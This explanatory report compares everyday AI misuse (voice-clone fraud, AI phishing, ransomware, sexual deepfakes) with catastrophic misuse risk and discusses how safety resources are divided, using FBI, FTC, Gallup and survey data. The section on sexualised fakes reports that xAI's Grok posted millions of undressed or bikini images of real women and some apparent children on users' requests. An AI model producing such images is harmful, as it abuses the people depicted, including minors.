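# Everyday AI Misuse and Catastrophic AI Risk: How Safety Effort Is and Should Be Divided

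## What is being compared, and what is there to divide?

People can misuse artificial intelligence (AI) on very different scales. Some use it for scams, harassment or faked sexual images, which hurt one person or a few at a time. Others might use it to kill thousands or millions of people, or to disable systems that a whole country depends on. The companies that build AI models and the governments that oversee them want to prevent both, but they have limited staff, money and time. Most of the time spent on one problem is unavailable for the other, and people disagree about how to divide these resources.

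### Two cases

In July 2025 Sharon Brightwell, who lives near Tampa, Florida, answered a call from what sounded like her daughter. The caller was hysterical and said she had hit a pregnant woman with her car, according to The Independent's *Woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice*. A man claiming to be the daughter's lawyer then asked for $15,000 in cash as bail. Brightwell withdrew the money and gave it in a box to a driver who came to the house. Her daughter was safe in a nearby suburb, and the family says the voice was an AI clone. The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Scam Defrauds Florida Woman of $15,000* (2025), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, counts both the lost money and the distress as harm.

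One such call is a matter for the local police, but the calls also concern AI companies because criminals can repeat them cheaply. *Νέα επικίνδυνη απάτη* (Τσαϊλάρη, 2026), a HuffPost article, reports that a criminal group in Greece took more than €1 million by cloning the voices of victims' relatives and through other frauds and thefts. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 internet crime complaints in 2025 that involved AI in some way.

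The opposite case is a single attack that kills a great many people, for which there are only small precedents. Eight people died in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (2026) reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had blocked the attacker's account eight months earlier without alerting the police. The article also cites Tech Against Terrorism's count of more than 30 publicly known cases in which people used AI to prepare or carry out violence, with over 70 deaths in total. Some plots fail early, as when police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August 2026 who had allegedly used AI in planning a school attack. The ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), a study of terrorists' use of chatbots, opens with that case.

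Safety researchers worry most about harm on a far larger scale. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) works through one scenario, in which a novice uses an AI assistant to try to synthesise a pathogen that could start a pandemic. Tech Against Terrorism has counted far fewer deaths than a pandemic could cause, so any estimate of the danger has to rest more on models, tests and expert judgement than on past events.

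### Two ends and a middle

*Distributed harm* consists of many separate small or moderate harms to different people. *Distributed misuse* is the part that people cause on purpose with AI, such as fraud and harassment. Some distributed harm is unintended. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists biased hiring software and leaks of personal data among the harms that AI already does to individuals. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of an event that causes mass deaths or comparable damage. It also includes more than misuse, since an AI system might cause a disaster by pursuing goals that nobody intended.

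How many deaths make a catastrophe is a matter of convention, and the conventions differ widely. Grey and Segerie use the word for risks that affect roughly 10 percent of the world's population, or 800 million people. California's law on advanced AI sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A probability of "AI catastrophe" therefore means little unless its author states the threshold.

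AI misuse can cause a wide range of harm between the scam call and the pandemic. In November 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with using AI to imitate the voices of chief executives and lawyers so that employees would wire money to accounts the group controlled. The trick is the same as in Brightwell's phone call, but on a larger scale. The alleged losses come to more than $129 million, and ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) names two hospital systems among the victims, which lost about $4.8 million and $3 million.

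Ransomware, software that locks a victim's computers until someone pays, covers even more of the range. An attack on a small firm is a moderate private loss, while one on a hospital or a power company could endanger lives. The FBI received 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, with reported losses of about $32 million. That sum greatly understates the harm because it normally leaves out lost business, time, wages and equipment, and some victims report no figure at all. Only 16 of the complaints that involved AI concerned ransomware, but victims usually can't tell whether the attacker used AI.

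*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) assigns $10,000 of harm to a successful phishing attack (a message that tricks someone into giving up a password), $550,000 to ransomware at a small or medium-sized business, $4 million to ransomware at a large one, $500 million to the compromise of a widely used software supplier and $10 billion to a national-scale compromise. These values were chosen to illustrate a method, and real figures may differ a good deal. Even so, cybercrime includes harms of many sizes between the smallest and the largest, so any line between "everyday" and "catastrophic" is a choice.

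### Expected harm

To compare a frequent small harm with a rare large one, analysts usually start from expected harm, the average that a type of misuse would cause per year over a very long run:

E[H] = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm done by a success. The numbers in the next two examples are invented. Suppose scammers make a million voice-clone calls a year, one in 100 works, and each success costs the victim $10,000. Suppose also that ten groups a year attempt a mass-casualty attack, each has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, and a success does $100 billion of harm.

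| | Attempts per year (N) | Chance of success (P) | Harm per success (h) | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam calls | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | $10,000 | $100 million |
| Attack | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | $100 billion | $100 million |
| Attack, higher chance | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Attack, lower chance | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | $100 billion | $10 million |

The top two rows have the same average annual loss, but people would experience them very differently. The scams cost about $100 million every year, while the attack causes no losses in 999 years out of 1,000 and costs $100 billion at once in the remaining year.

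Raising or lowering only the attack's chance of success by a factor of ten makes the attack ten times worse than the scams or a tenth as bad. Experience would hardly help anyone choose between the rows. A decade without a successful attack has a probability of about 99 percent if the chance per attempt is one in 10,000, and about 90 percent if it is one in 1,000, so such a decade is weak evidence for the lower figure. By contrast, if the success rate of scam calls doubled, there would be 10,000 more victims each year, and even a patchy complaints system would probably show the change.

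These inputs can be broken down further. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) splits the number of attempts into the number of people able to attack and the number of attempts each makes in a year. AI could raise either. The chance of success is often a product too, because an attack may need several steps to work. If there are four steps and each works half the time, the whole attack works one time in 16. An AI model that made one step certain would double that to one in eight. If the remaining steps were physical, such as laboratory work, and the model's advice didn't improve them, it couldn't raise the chance any further.

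The formula gives a yearly total, whereas a threshold like California's applies to a single incident. As Anterola and colleagues point out, a type of crime can cost far more than $1 billion a year without any single incident costing that much.

### What AI adds

For decisions about AI, the relevant quantity is usually *additional harm*, meaning harm that would not have occurred without AI. It equals the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. In the earlier example of two $100 million harms, if the scammers would have taken $80 million anyway with older tricks, AI added $20 million. If the attackers would have had half the chance of success without AI, it added $50 million. The attack now ranks above the scams, but that ranking depends entirely on what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe.

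The FBI's figure of $893 million in losses from AI-related complaints is therefore only part of the answer, because some of those victims would have lost money to a scammer who didn't use AI. The 70 deaths call for the same caution, because a killer's use of a chatbot does not establish that the killing depended on it.

Modellers also disagree about which parts of the risk calculation AI changes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* holds the number of attempts per year fixed in its pathogen calculation and assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. This leaves out people who would never have tried without AI. Anterola and colleagues let AI increase the number of attempts and, for most types of attack, the success rate, but they hold harm per success fixed, so their model does not count the added harm when AI makes an attack worse.

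### Heavy tails and the price of a small risk

The average harm per success, h, is easy to estimate when the cases resemble each other. Fraud losses are already uneven. In the FBI data for all internet crime in 2025, investment scams made up about 7 percent of complaints and 41 percent of losses. But there are so many victims that no single loss changes the total much.

A *heavy tail* is a more extreme pattern, in which a few events account for much of the total harm. Epidemics are the standard example. Grey and Segerie give 50 to 100 million deaths for the influenza pandemic of 1918, while most outbreaks kill a tiny fraction of that. If 999 of 1,000 successful biological attacks killed 7,000 people each and one killed 50 million, that one attack would cause almost nine tenths of the deaths. Someone who had studied 100 of the others, however carefully, would put the average at 7,000 when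 it is about 57,000.

To count deaths and stolen money in one sum, governments use the *value of a statistical life*, which converts a small reduction in the risk of death into money. The name misleads people. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains that the measure values a reduction in risk and is "not the valuation of life as such". If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to lower their own risk of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million for a change that prevents, on average, one death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current American figure for analyses with a base year of 2025.

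At that rate, the $100 billion attack in the table corresponds to about 7,000 deaths. But the rate is uncertain. For a slightly older central value of $13.2 million, the FAA gives a range of $7.9 million to $18.5 million for testing how much a result depends on it. Across that range, 7,000 deaths are equivalent to between $55 billion and $130 billion. It is also a stretch to apply a price for tiny individual risks to the sudden death of a large part of a population.

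### What there is to divide

Staff are the most obvious scarce resource. They have to work out how an attack might unfold, test whether a model could help with it, investigate suspicious accounts and decide, as in the Tumbler Ridge case, whether to call the police. Computing power is also scarce, since the chips that run safety tests and scan conversations could otherwise be used to serve customers. Research time goes either to better ways of detecting fraud or to keeping dangerous biological information out of a model's answers, and few researchers are expert in both.

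Safeguards are the refusals, filters, account monitoring, identity checks and bans that limit misuse of a deployed model. Companies also have to choose where to make them strict, because a stricter filter turns away more honest users. A company might accept turning away some honest users who ask about viruses but not those who want help with a persuasive e-mail, or it might do the reverse.

Delaying a release is an even greater sacrifice. A company can hold a model back until its protections improve, or release it in a narrower form. Anterola and colleagues compare options ranging from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter, to use only inside the company, with public internet access and access for vetted customers in between. Regulators also have limited inspectors and political attention, and a legislature that spends its session on faked sexual images may not have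 time to address pandemics.

The split often happens early, when a company decides which harms to study. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, directs its misuse work at severe harm. Staff first describe plausible routes to such harm and the damage they would cause, then test models for the abilities those routes require. They also set capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous ability at which stronger protections begin. These protections include security against theft, safety training, and controls on how customers use the model. Under this scheme, a model too weak to help with severe harm needs none of these protections, even if it can write convincing scam messages.

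Some safety effort addresses both everyday misuse and catastrophic risk. In the illustrative model by Anterola and colleagues, vetting customers blocks all but about 1 percent of low-skill attackers, but nearly all state-backed attackers keep access because they can pose as legitimate clients. These percentages are guesses, but if they are roughly right, much of the benefit of a measure introduced to prevent catastrophe may come from reducing ordinary crime.

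### Three questions that get mixed up

Which harm is larger is a hard factual question about how many attempts are made, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. The answer can depend on whether we count total harm or only additional harm, and converting deaths into dollars requires a value judgement before any calculation.

Even perfect data would not settle which harm deserves more weight. Two people could agree on every number in the table and still disagree, because one thinks a disaster with no recovery is worse than its expected harm implies, while the other might care more about harm that is certain and happening now. Grey and Segerie report that some researchers argue for giving priority to improbable disasters because humanity couldn't learn from the mistake afterwards.

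The last question is where extra effort would prevent more harm, which depends on how much the added work would reduce each problem. Suppose a company faces the table's two harms, each expected to total $100 million a year, and has ten more staff to assign. If they worked on fraud, they would cut losses by 2 percent and prevent $2 million of expected harm a year. If they worked on the attack, they would cut its chance of success by a tenth and prevent $10 million. The attack would be the better assignment even if fraud did four times as much harm as the table supposes. But if 200 people were already working on the attack and ten more would lower its chance of success by only 1 percent, they would prevent just $1 million there and do more good on fraud.

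## How much do AI-assisted fraud and cybercrime cost?

Nobody knows precisely how much scams cost, with or without AI. *'What a fool I was'* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) gives a figure of $15.9 billion in reported losses and cites estimates of more than $500 billion a year, over thirty times as much. Much of the gap between such figures comes from guesses about victims who never report. The AI share is even harder to estimate, because nobody can count AI use that the victim didn't notice.

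### The FBI's first count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which takes reports from the public through a website, received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. It began tagging complaints as AI-related that year. The 22,364 tagged complaints had losses of $893 million, which is about 2 percent of all complaints and 4 percent of all losses. There is no count for earlier years, so these figures can't show whether AI-related crime is growing.

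The FBI applies its AI tag when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", and nobody has to establish that the criminal used AI. A father who suspects that a voice on the phone was cloned is counted, whether or not he is right. Someone who put her savings into a bogus fund that claimed to trade with AI could be counted too, even if the fraudsters wrote every message by hand. The tag leaves out victims who don't notice the AI, such as a man who believes a chatbot's love letters came from a woman. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a trade-press article, calls the $893 million a minimum. That is true only if the AI cases victims missed outweigh the ones they wrongly suspected, which is likely but unproven.

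Complaints that mention AI account for $632 million of the more than $8 billion in losses from investment scams. The FBI concludes from this that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, but the gap would also exist if many of these scams didn't use AI.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
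| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | $18.8 million | 1.4% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Phishing | 803 | $10.3 million | 4.8% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |

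These are the main rows of the FBI's breakdown. All its rows add up to 13,496 complaints and $799 million, which leaves roughly 8,900 complaints and $95 million that the breakdown doesn't assign to a crime type.

Investment scams account for the largest share of the losses. The average AI-related investment scam cost its victim about $145,000, and most of the money lost in AI-related complaints was in cases that involved cryptocurrency. Scammers use chatbots to hold thousands of seemingly personal conversations at once, and fake videos of celebrities or executives to promote the investment. "Distress" scams, in which the caller uses a cloned voice to beg a parent or grandparent for money, get most of the publicity, but victims reported losing only a little over $5 million to them in 2025, less than 1 percent of AI-related losses. The 16 ransomware complaints that mentioned AI included no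 reported losses.

### People who never report

The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, keeps a separate tally. *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026), a summary of the agency's testimony by the law firm Orrick, says Americans sent the FTC 3 million fraud reports in 2025. The losses came to $15.9 billion, about 25 percent more than the year before. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* says the tally pools reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies and companies. An official told the newspaper that part of the increase came from a sharp rise in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more.

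Adding this to the FBI's $20.9 billion would count some losses twice, because the two agencies cover many of the same crimes and a victim can complain to both. Investment scams are the largest category in both datasets. AARP reports that they account for $7.9 billion in the FTC data, and the FBI's figure is $8.6 billion. The FBI total also includes about $3 billion from business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment.

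Both tallies miss everyone who stays silent. A survey gets round this by asking a random sample of people, including those who told no one. For Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), the polling company questioned 5,173 American adults by web and post in January and February 2026. It found that 5.8 percent had personally lost money to a scammer in 2025, and that their average loss was $4,371. The country has about 267 million adults, so

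0.058 × 267 million × $4,371 ≈ $68 billion

from about 15 million victims. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from $33 billion to $114 billion.

That interval is wide because a few large losses account for much of the total. The median scam in the survey cost $500, but each respondent represents about 52,000 adults, so one who lost $100,000 would add roughly $5 billion to the national estimate. With a few hundred victims in the sample, one more or one fewer loss of that size would change the estimate a lot.

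Gallup's figure also excludes scams on teenagers, as well as identity theft and card fraud unless the criminal personally tricked the victim. It counts only the costliest scam in each household. It includes money that victims later got back, though two thirds of them recovered nothing. The funders include JPMorganChase, AT&T and Meta, which have an interest in how people see the problem, but Gallup published its questions and calculations, so anyone can check how it reached the total.

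Other polls give figures similar to Gallup's once differences in definition are taken into account. Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026) reports that in a February 2026 AP-NORC poll, about 3 in 10 Americans said they had at some time lost money or personal information to a scam. Gallup's lifetime figure, which covers only money, is 24 percent. The security company F-Secure puts the number of American victims at 40 million a year, far above Gallup's 15 million. But TechRadar's *Scams are getting so much more efficient* reports that only 52 percent of the victims in F-Secure's survey lost money. If that share holds for the 40 million, about 21 million lost money, which is much closer to Gallup's figure.

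Most victims tell someone about a scam, but few file a federal complaint. In Gallup's survey, victims reported 55 percent of scams to a bank but only 13 percent to the FTC or federal law enforcement. Among those who reported to nobody, three quarters thought it wouldn't help them get their money back, and 58 percent were unsure where to report. Companies keep quiet too. According to CSIS's *Who Pays?*, the casino operator Caesars paid $15 million in ransom in 2023, and the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges paid $19 million in 2026. Together, these payments exceed all the ransomware losses in the FBI's 2025 data.

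### Multiplying what people do report

A simpler way to account for unreported fraud is to scale up the reported total, as the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) does with the FBI data. A 2017 government survey found that about 14 percent of fraud victims go to law enforcement. Multiplying the FBI's total of $20.877 billion by about 7.1 (1 divided by 0.14) gives $148.2 billion. Applying the same multiplier to the FBI's $893 million of AI-related losses gives $6.3 billion.

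Gallup's data suggest that victims who don't report a scam lose less, on average, than those who do. The calculation's weak step is assuming that both groups lose the same amount. Victims reported 3 percent of scams under $125 to federal authorities, 11 percent of those between $125 and $1,999, and 20 percent of those of $2,000 or more. Large losses make up most of the money, so the multiplier for dollars lost should be smaller than the one for the number of victims. If 20 percent of losses were reported, the multiplier would be 5 and the total about $104 billion. Gallup's own estimate of total losses is 4.3 times the losses reported to the FTC, even though victims reported only one scam in eight to a federal agency.

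The federation calls its multiplier conservative because some studies find that only 4 or 5 percent of victims report the crime, which would imply multiplying by 20 or more. Its estimate also leaves out indirect losses such as legal and administrative costs. The federation is suing Meta over scam advertising, so it isn't a neutral party, but the bigger problem is that nobody has measured the reporting rate for the mix of people and companies in the FBI's files.

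The multiplication is even less reliable for AI. It adds victims who noticed AI but didn't complain, assuming they are like those who did complain, and it leaves out victims who complained without noticing that AI was used.

Small changes in the assumed reporting rate greatly change estimates of total fraud losses. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* cites an FTC estimate that Americans lost $196 billion to fraud in a single year, when reported losses were $12.5 billion, and says that between 2 and 6.7 percent of victims report. Dividing reported losses by 6.7 percent gives $187 billion, while dividing them by 2 percent gives $625 billion.

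### The world total

In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) tried to establish a global baseline so that AI companies could judge how much harm a given increase would do. They reviewed 27 estimates, then built their own from three parts.

The first is the cost to businesses and public bodies, about $200 billion a year. The estimate starts from a British government survey in which 43 percent of firms had suffered a breach or attack within a year. Of those, 16 percent had suffered material harm, and their worst incident cost them £8,260 on average. That averages about $726 across all British firms, harmed or not. The researchers tripled this figure to allow for incidents other than the worst, multiplied it by 1.4 million firms, added the public sector in proportion to its share of the economy, and scaled the result to the world by GDP. They acknowledge that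 the tripling is a guess. The survey obtained cost data from fewer than 80 large firms, so including or excluding one very large employer could shift the average.

The second part, also about $200 billion, is money stolen from individuals. This estimate is again scaled up to the world, from a 2020 survey of roughly 10,000 American adults. The third part is $100 billion of spending on defence. Market research firms put global spending on cybersecurity at around $200 billion. The researchers assumed that half of it goes on prevention and half on cleaning up after attacks, which the first part already covers.

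AI-assisted fraud and cybercrime cost about $500 billion in total, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Much of that is spent on prevention and recovery rather than lost to theft. Prevention accounts for a fifth of the total, and recovery accounts for well over half of the business component.

As a cross-check, Lukosiute and colleagues also estimated global losses from the $16.6 billion reported to the FBI for 2024. Assuming that losses around the world are proportional to GDP, the global total is about $630 billion if only a tenth of losses are reported to the FBI, and about $70 billion if nine tenths are. They consider the nine-tenths case extreme, but they have only low to moderate confidence in the method.

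| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Annual total | Part linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Fraud reported in the US | Adds up reports | $15.9 billion | – |
| FBI | Reported internet crime, mostly in the US | Adds up complaints | $20.9 billion | $893 million |
| Gallup | Scams on US adults, reported or not | Random survey | $68 billion ($33–114 billion) | 12% of scams |
| Consumer Federation of America | The FBI's crimes, reported or not | FBI total × 7.1 | $148 billion | $6.3 billion |
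| Lukosiute and colleagues | Cybercrime and online fraud worldwide, including defence | Surveys scaled by GDP, plus security spending | $500 billion ($100 billion–1 trillion) | – |

Gallup's respondents thought the scammer had used AI or a deepfake in 12 percent of scams. That is five or six times the AI share of FBI complaints, perhaps because Gallup asked everyone directly about AI, while the FBI tags a complaint as AI-related only if AI comes up in it. Respondents could have missed AI use or suspected it where there was none, and the figure comes from fewer than 500 scams.

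### Forecasts, and who makes them

In the best-known forecast, the industry publisher Cybersecurity Ventures predicted that cybercrime would cost the world $10.5 trillion in 2025, much more than any figure in the table. Its *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) explains that the company had been compounding the figure from $3 trillion in 2015 and $6 trillion in 2021.

The forecast for 2025 is about twenty times the central estimate by Lukosiute and colleagues and ten times the top of their interval. Part of the reason is that the forecast includes lost productivity, stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. These losses are real and hard to measure, but they would have to total at least $9 trillion a year, nearly a tenth of the world's output, to explain the whole gap.

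The prediction's starting level looks like a bigger problem than its growth rate. Going from $6 trillion to $10.5 trillion in four years takes growth of about 15 percent a year, and the losses people reported to the FBI grew by about 32 percent a year over the same period, though some of that may be a greater willingness to report. Any error in the $6 trillion figure carries forward through compounding into the $10.5 trillion figure.

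*The Cascading Economic Ripple Effects of Cybercrime* reports that the World Economic Forum and the security company Fortinet, among others, repeated the forecast. Its publisher, Cybersecurity Ventures, describes the number there as "a call to action". Lukosiute and colleagues warn that vendors' estimates may be inflated because companies that sell protection have a reason to prefer big numbers.

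Implausible totals also come from sources without a commercial motive. In 2018 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, published three models of the cost, and the highest estimate was $22.5 trillion. One of the other two models counted every asset, including cornfields, as exposed to cyberattack. Lukosiute and colleagues treat all three as estimates of what attackers could conceivably destroy, rather than what they do destroy in a year.

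### How much did AI add?

None of these totals measures how much harm AI added, since they include money that scammers would have taken without it. The trend in losses doesn't show this either. Losses reported to the FBI rose by about 64 percent in 2021 and 49 percent in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They rose by 21, 33 and 26 percent in the next three years. Fraud was already growing quickly before ChatGPT, so its growth since then is weak evidence that chatbots are responsible, though it might have levelled off without AI.

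Suppose, for illustration, that AI lets a scam operation take $125 instead of $100. A fifth of its takings would then be due to AI. That share is about $180 million a year of the FBI's $893 million and about $1.3 billion of the federation's $6.3 billion. Using Gallup's figures, it is roughly $1.6 billion, if AI scams cost as much on average as other scams. If AI doubled the takings, half would be due to AI, and the three estimates would range from about $450 million to $4 billion. These sums cover only the United States, and no data yet show which multiplier is right.

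AI's effect is even harder to detect in global losses. If the total is $500 billion a year, a 2 percent rise would add $10 billion and a 20 percent rise would add $100 billion. An analyst could easily miss either, because the interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that AI-driven increases are not directly detectable in the damage data. They suggest watching for other signs, such as AI-written code in malicious software, talk of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in whom fraud operations employ. Employment changes could be informative because many investment scams come from compounds in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. If a compound took the same money with half the workers, that would be a sign that AI was doing the work, even though losses hadn't changed.

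AI also helps defenders spot suspicious payments and find software flaws before criminals do. The researchers do not rule out that AI reduces cybercrime overall.

### What experiments show

Experiments can isolate AI's contribution better than complaint data can, because researchers decide who receives what. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent phishing e-mails to 101 people in four groups. Generic phishing e-mails got 12 percent of recipients to click the link. Personalised e-mails got 54 percent to click, whether human experts wrote them or an AI system researched and wrote them by itself. When a person checked and improved the AI's work, the rate was 56 percent. The groups were small, so the gap between 54 and 56 percent isn't meaningful, but the gap between 12 and 54 percent is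 too large to attribute to chance.

How much AI helps a criminal depends on what it replaces. If he already employed skilled writers, AI saves their wages but gets no more clicks per message. If he was sending everyone the same crude message, AI more than quadruples his success rate. Most criminals can't afford an expert to study each target, so AI probably matters most because it makes tailoring messages to ordinary people cheap enough to be worthwhile.

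Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models Be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested AI-written phishing e-mails on 108 older volunteers, and 11 percent fell for them. The study had no comparison group that received human-written messages, so it shows that AI-written e-mails work on some people but not whether they work better than human-written ones. In both studies, too, a click is only the first step, and many people who click would stop before typing in a password or sending money.

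Voice cloning has had less testing against real losses. *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80 percent of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they correctly identified clones only about 60 percent of the time. The listening test did not simulate a scam call. A parent knows a child's voice far better than a stranger's, but a frightened parent on a poor phone line has less chance to listen carefully. The study makes it plausible that cloning helps scammers, but it does not measure how often their calls succeed.

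### The attacks of autumn 2026

The clearest sign of a change in real crime came in autumn 2026 and concerned hacking more than scams. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial models.

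Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate was at least seven times higher. Observers think many of the breaches involved AI, but the count doesn't separate those from the rest, and one flaw in a widely used product can produce a burst of reports. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, as Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports.

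All three warnings concern the number of attacks or their targets, and none includes an estimate of the cost of the damage. An eightfold rise in attempts could increase losses by much less than eightfold if most of the new attempts are weak, or by more if the victims include hospitals and power companies.

The British centre found that the attacks used familiar techniques but were faster, cheaper and more persistent. It judged that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen. In the expected-harm formula, AI had raised the number of attempts, but the chance that each succeeded still depended largely on whether the target had taken basic precautions, such as installing updates and requiring a second proof of identity at login. Many small firms, clinics and town councils have not taken these precautions.

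## How much harm from AI is not measured in money?

Extortion makes up 8 percent of the FBI's AI-related complaints but only 0.3 percent of the losses. The crime includes threats to publish a sexual image, real or faked, and a teenager who pays a blackmailer $200 may suffer far more than that sum suggests. Dollar totals also leave out a woman whose colleagues share a fake nude of her, because she lost no money. Evidence on these harms comes from image counts, hotline reports and surveys, which measure different things.

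### Sexual images faked without consent

The largest known burst of sexualised fakes came from Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has an account on the social network X, and in late December 2025 users began asking it to undress the women and children in real photos or put them in bikinis. It posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

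To estimate how many of the images were sexual, the New York Times reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of them. One model picked out images that contained women, the other judged whether those images were sexual, and people then checked a selection by hand. The reporters estimated that sexualised images of women made up at least 41 percent of everything Grok posted, or 1.8 million images.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts: 12,995 sexualised images, of which 101 probably showed children. The group scaled these up to the 4.6 million images it believed Grok had made, which gives about 3 million sexualised images. For children the sum is

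101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

The 3 million figure has a sampling error of only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is less precise because it is based on only 101 images, and the sample is consistent with anything from 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition of "sexualised" matters much more. The group counted any image of a person in underwear or swimwear, so the 3 million would include a picture that a woman requested of herself in a bikini. The group didn't examine users' requests, so it can't say how many of the people shown were real or had consented.

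Other counts differ because they cover other days or other images. Bouchaud, in *Grok Unleashed*, found people in minimal clothing in 53 percent of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January. The detection company Copyleaks put the rate at about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. The Times estimate is higher, averaging about 140 a minute, because Copyleaks counted only the images in the stream it watched, on the first day of the surge.

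Nobody has published the number of women depicted. The 1.8 million images would depict 180,000 women if each appeared in ten on average, or 18,000 if each appeared in 100.

Grok offers unusually good evidence of additional harm. Its output rose fourteenfold within days of Musk posting a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and fell sharply after X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 January. People's desire to make such images can't have changed that fast. Some users would have found another tool, but few other tools were as easy to use, and none would have published the result on a large social network. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images privately.

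No count includes those private images or images made with open-weight models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable models, each built to imitate a particular person, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since late 2022. Of more than 2,000 models examined more closely, 96 percent targeted women. Download figures don't show how many images were made, since each downloaded model could produce many or none. Researchers can, however, monitor the places where people share the images. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) collected 80,366 posts with images or videos from a community on the message board 4chan over 41 days, then used software to identify wholly synthetic pornography and real photos altered to remove clothes.

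### Asking the people in the pictures

Surveys count people instead of files. UNICEF's *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. Researchers surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country and applied each country's rate to its population of children online. The samples are representative, but the national figures are rough because even in the worst-affected countries, the rate of 1 in 25 amounts to only about 40 children per sample.

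Surveys differ by a factor of seven on how many American teenagers report appearing in AI-generated sexual images. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) found that 44 percent of a representative sample of 1,314 people aged 13 to 17 had seen sexual content they believed was AI-generated. Of those, 11 percent had seen themselves in it, or about 5 percent of all teenagers. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), from the child-protection group Thorn, found a similar 6 percent among 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. But *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) found that 36 percent of 557 teenagers reported a non-consensual image of themselves.

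Steel's figure is probably much too high. The participants came from a commercial online panel, and only 967 of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form agreed, so families with some experience of the problem may have been more likely to take part. The survey was for ages 13 to 17, but 264 of the teenagers gave an age outside that range, which suggests that the panel's records or the answers were unreliable. More than half of those who remained said they had made a nude image of themselves with an AI tool, whereas only 8 percent in the Common Sense Media survey had made any AI sexual content.

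The 5 percent figure is also flawed, because it includes teenagers who made the picture themselves and misses those who never saw the picture of them that circulated. If it is about right, roughly a million Americans aged 13 to 17 have been depicted at some time, whereas Steel's rate would mean more than 7 million. For adults, *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) found that 2.2 percent of more than 16,000 respondents in ten countries said they had been victims. Good figures are scarce partly because many studies combine deepfakes with leaked real photos, as *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence* points out.

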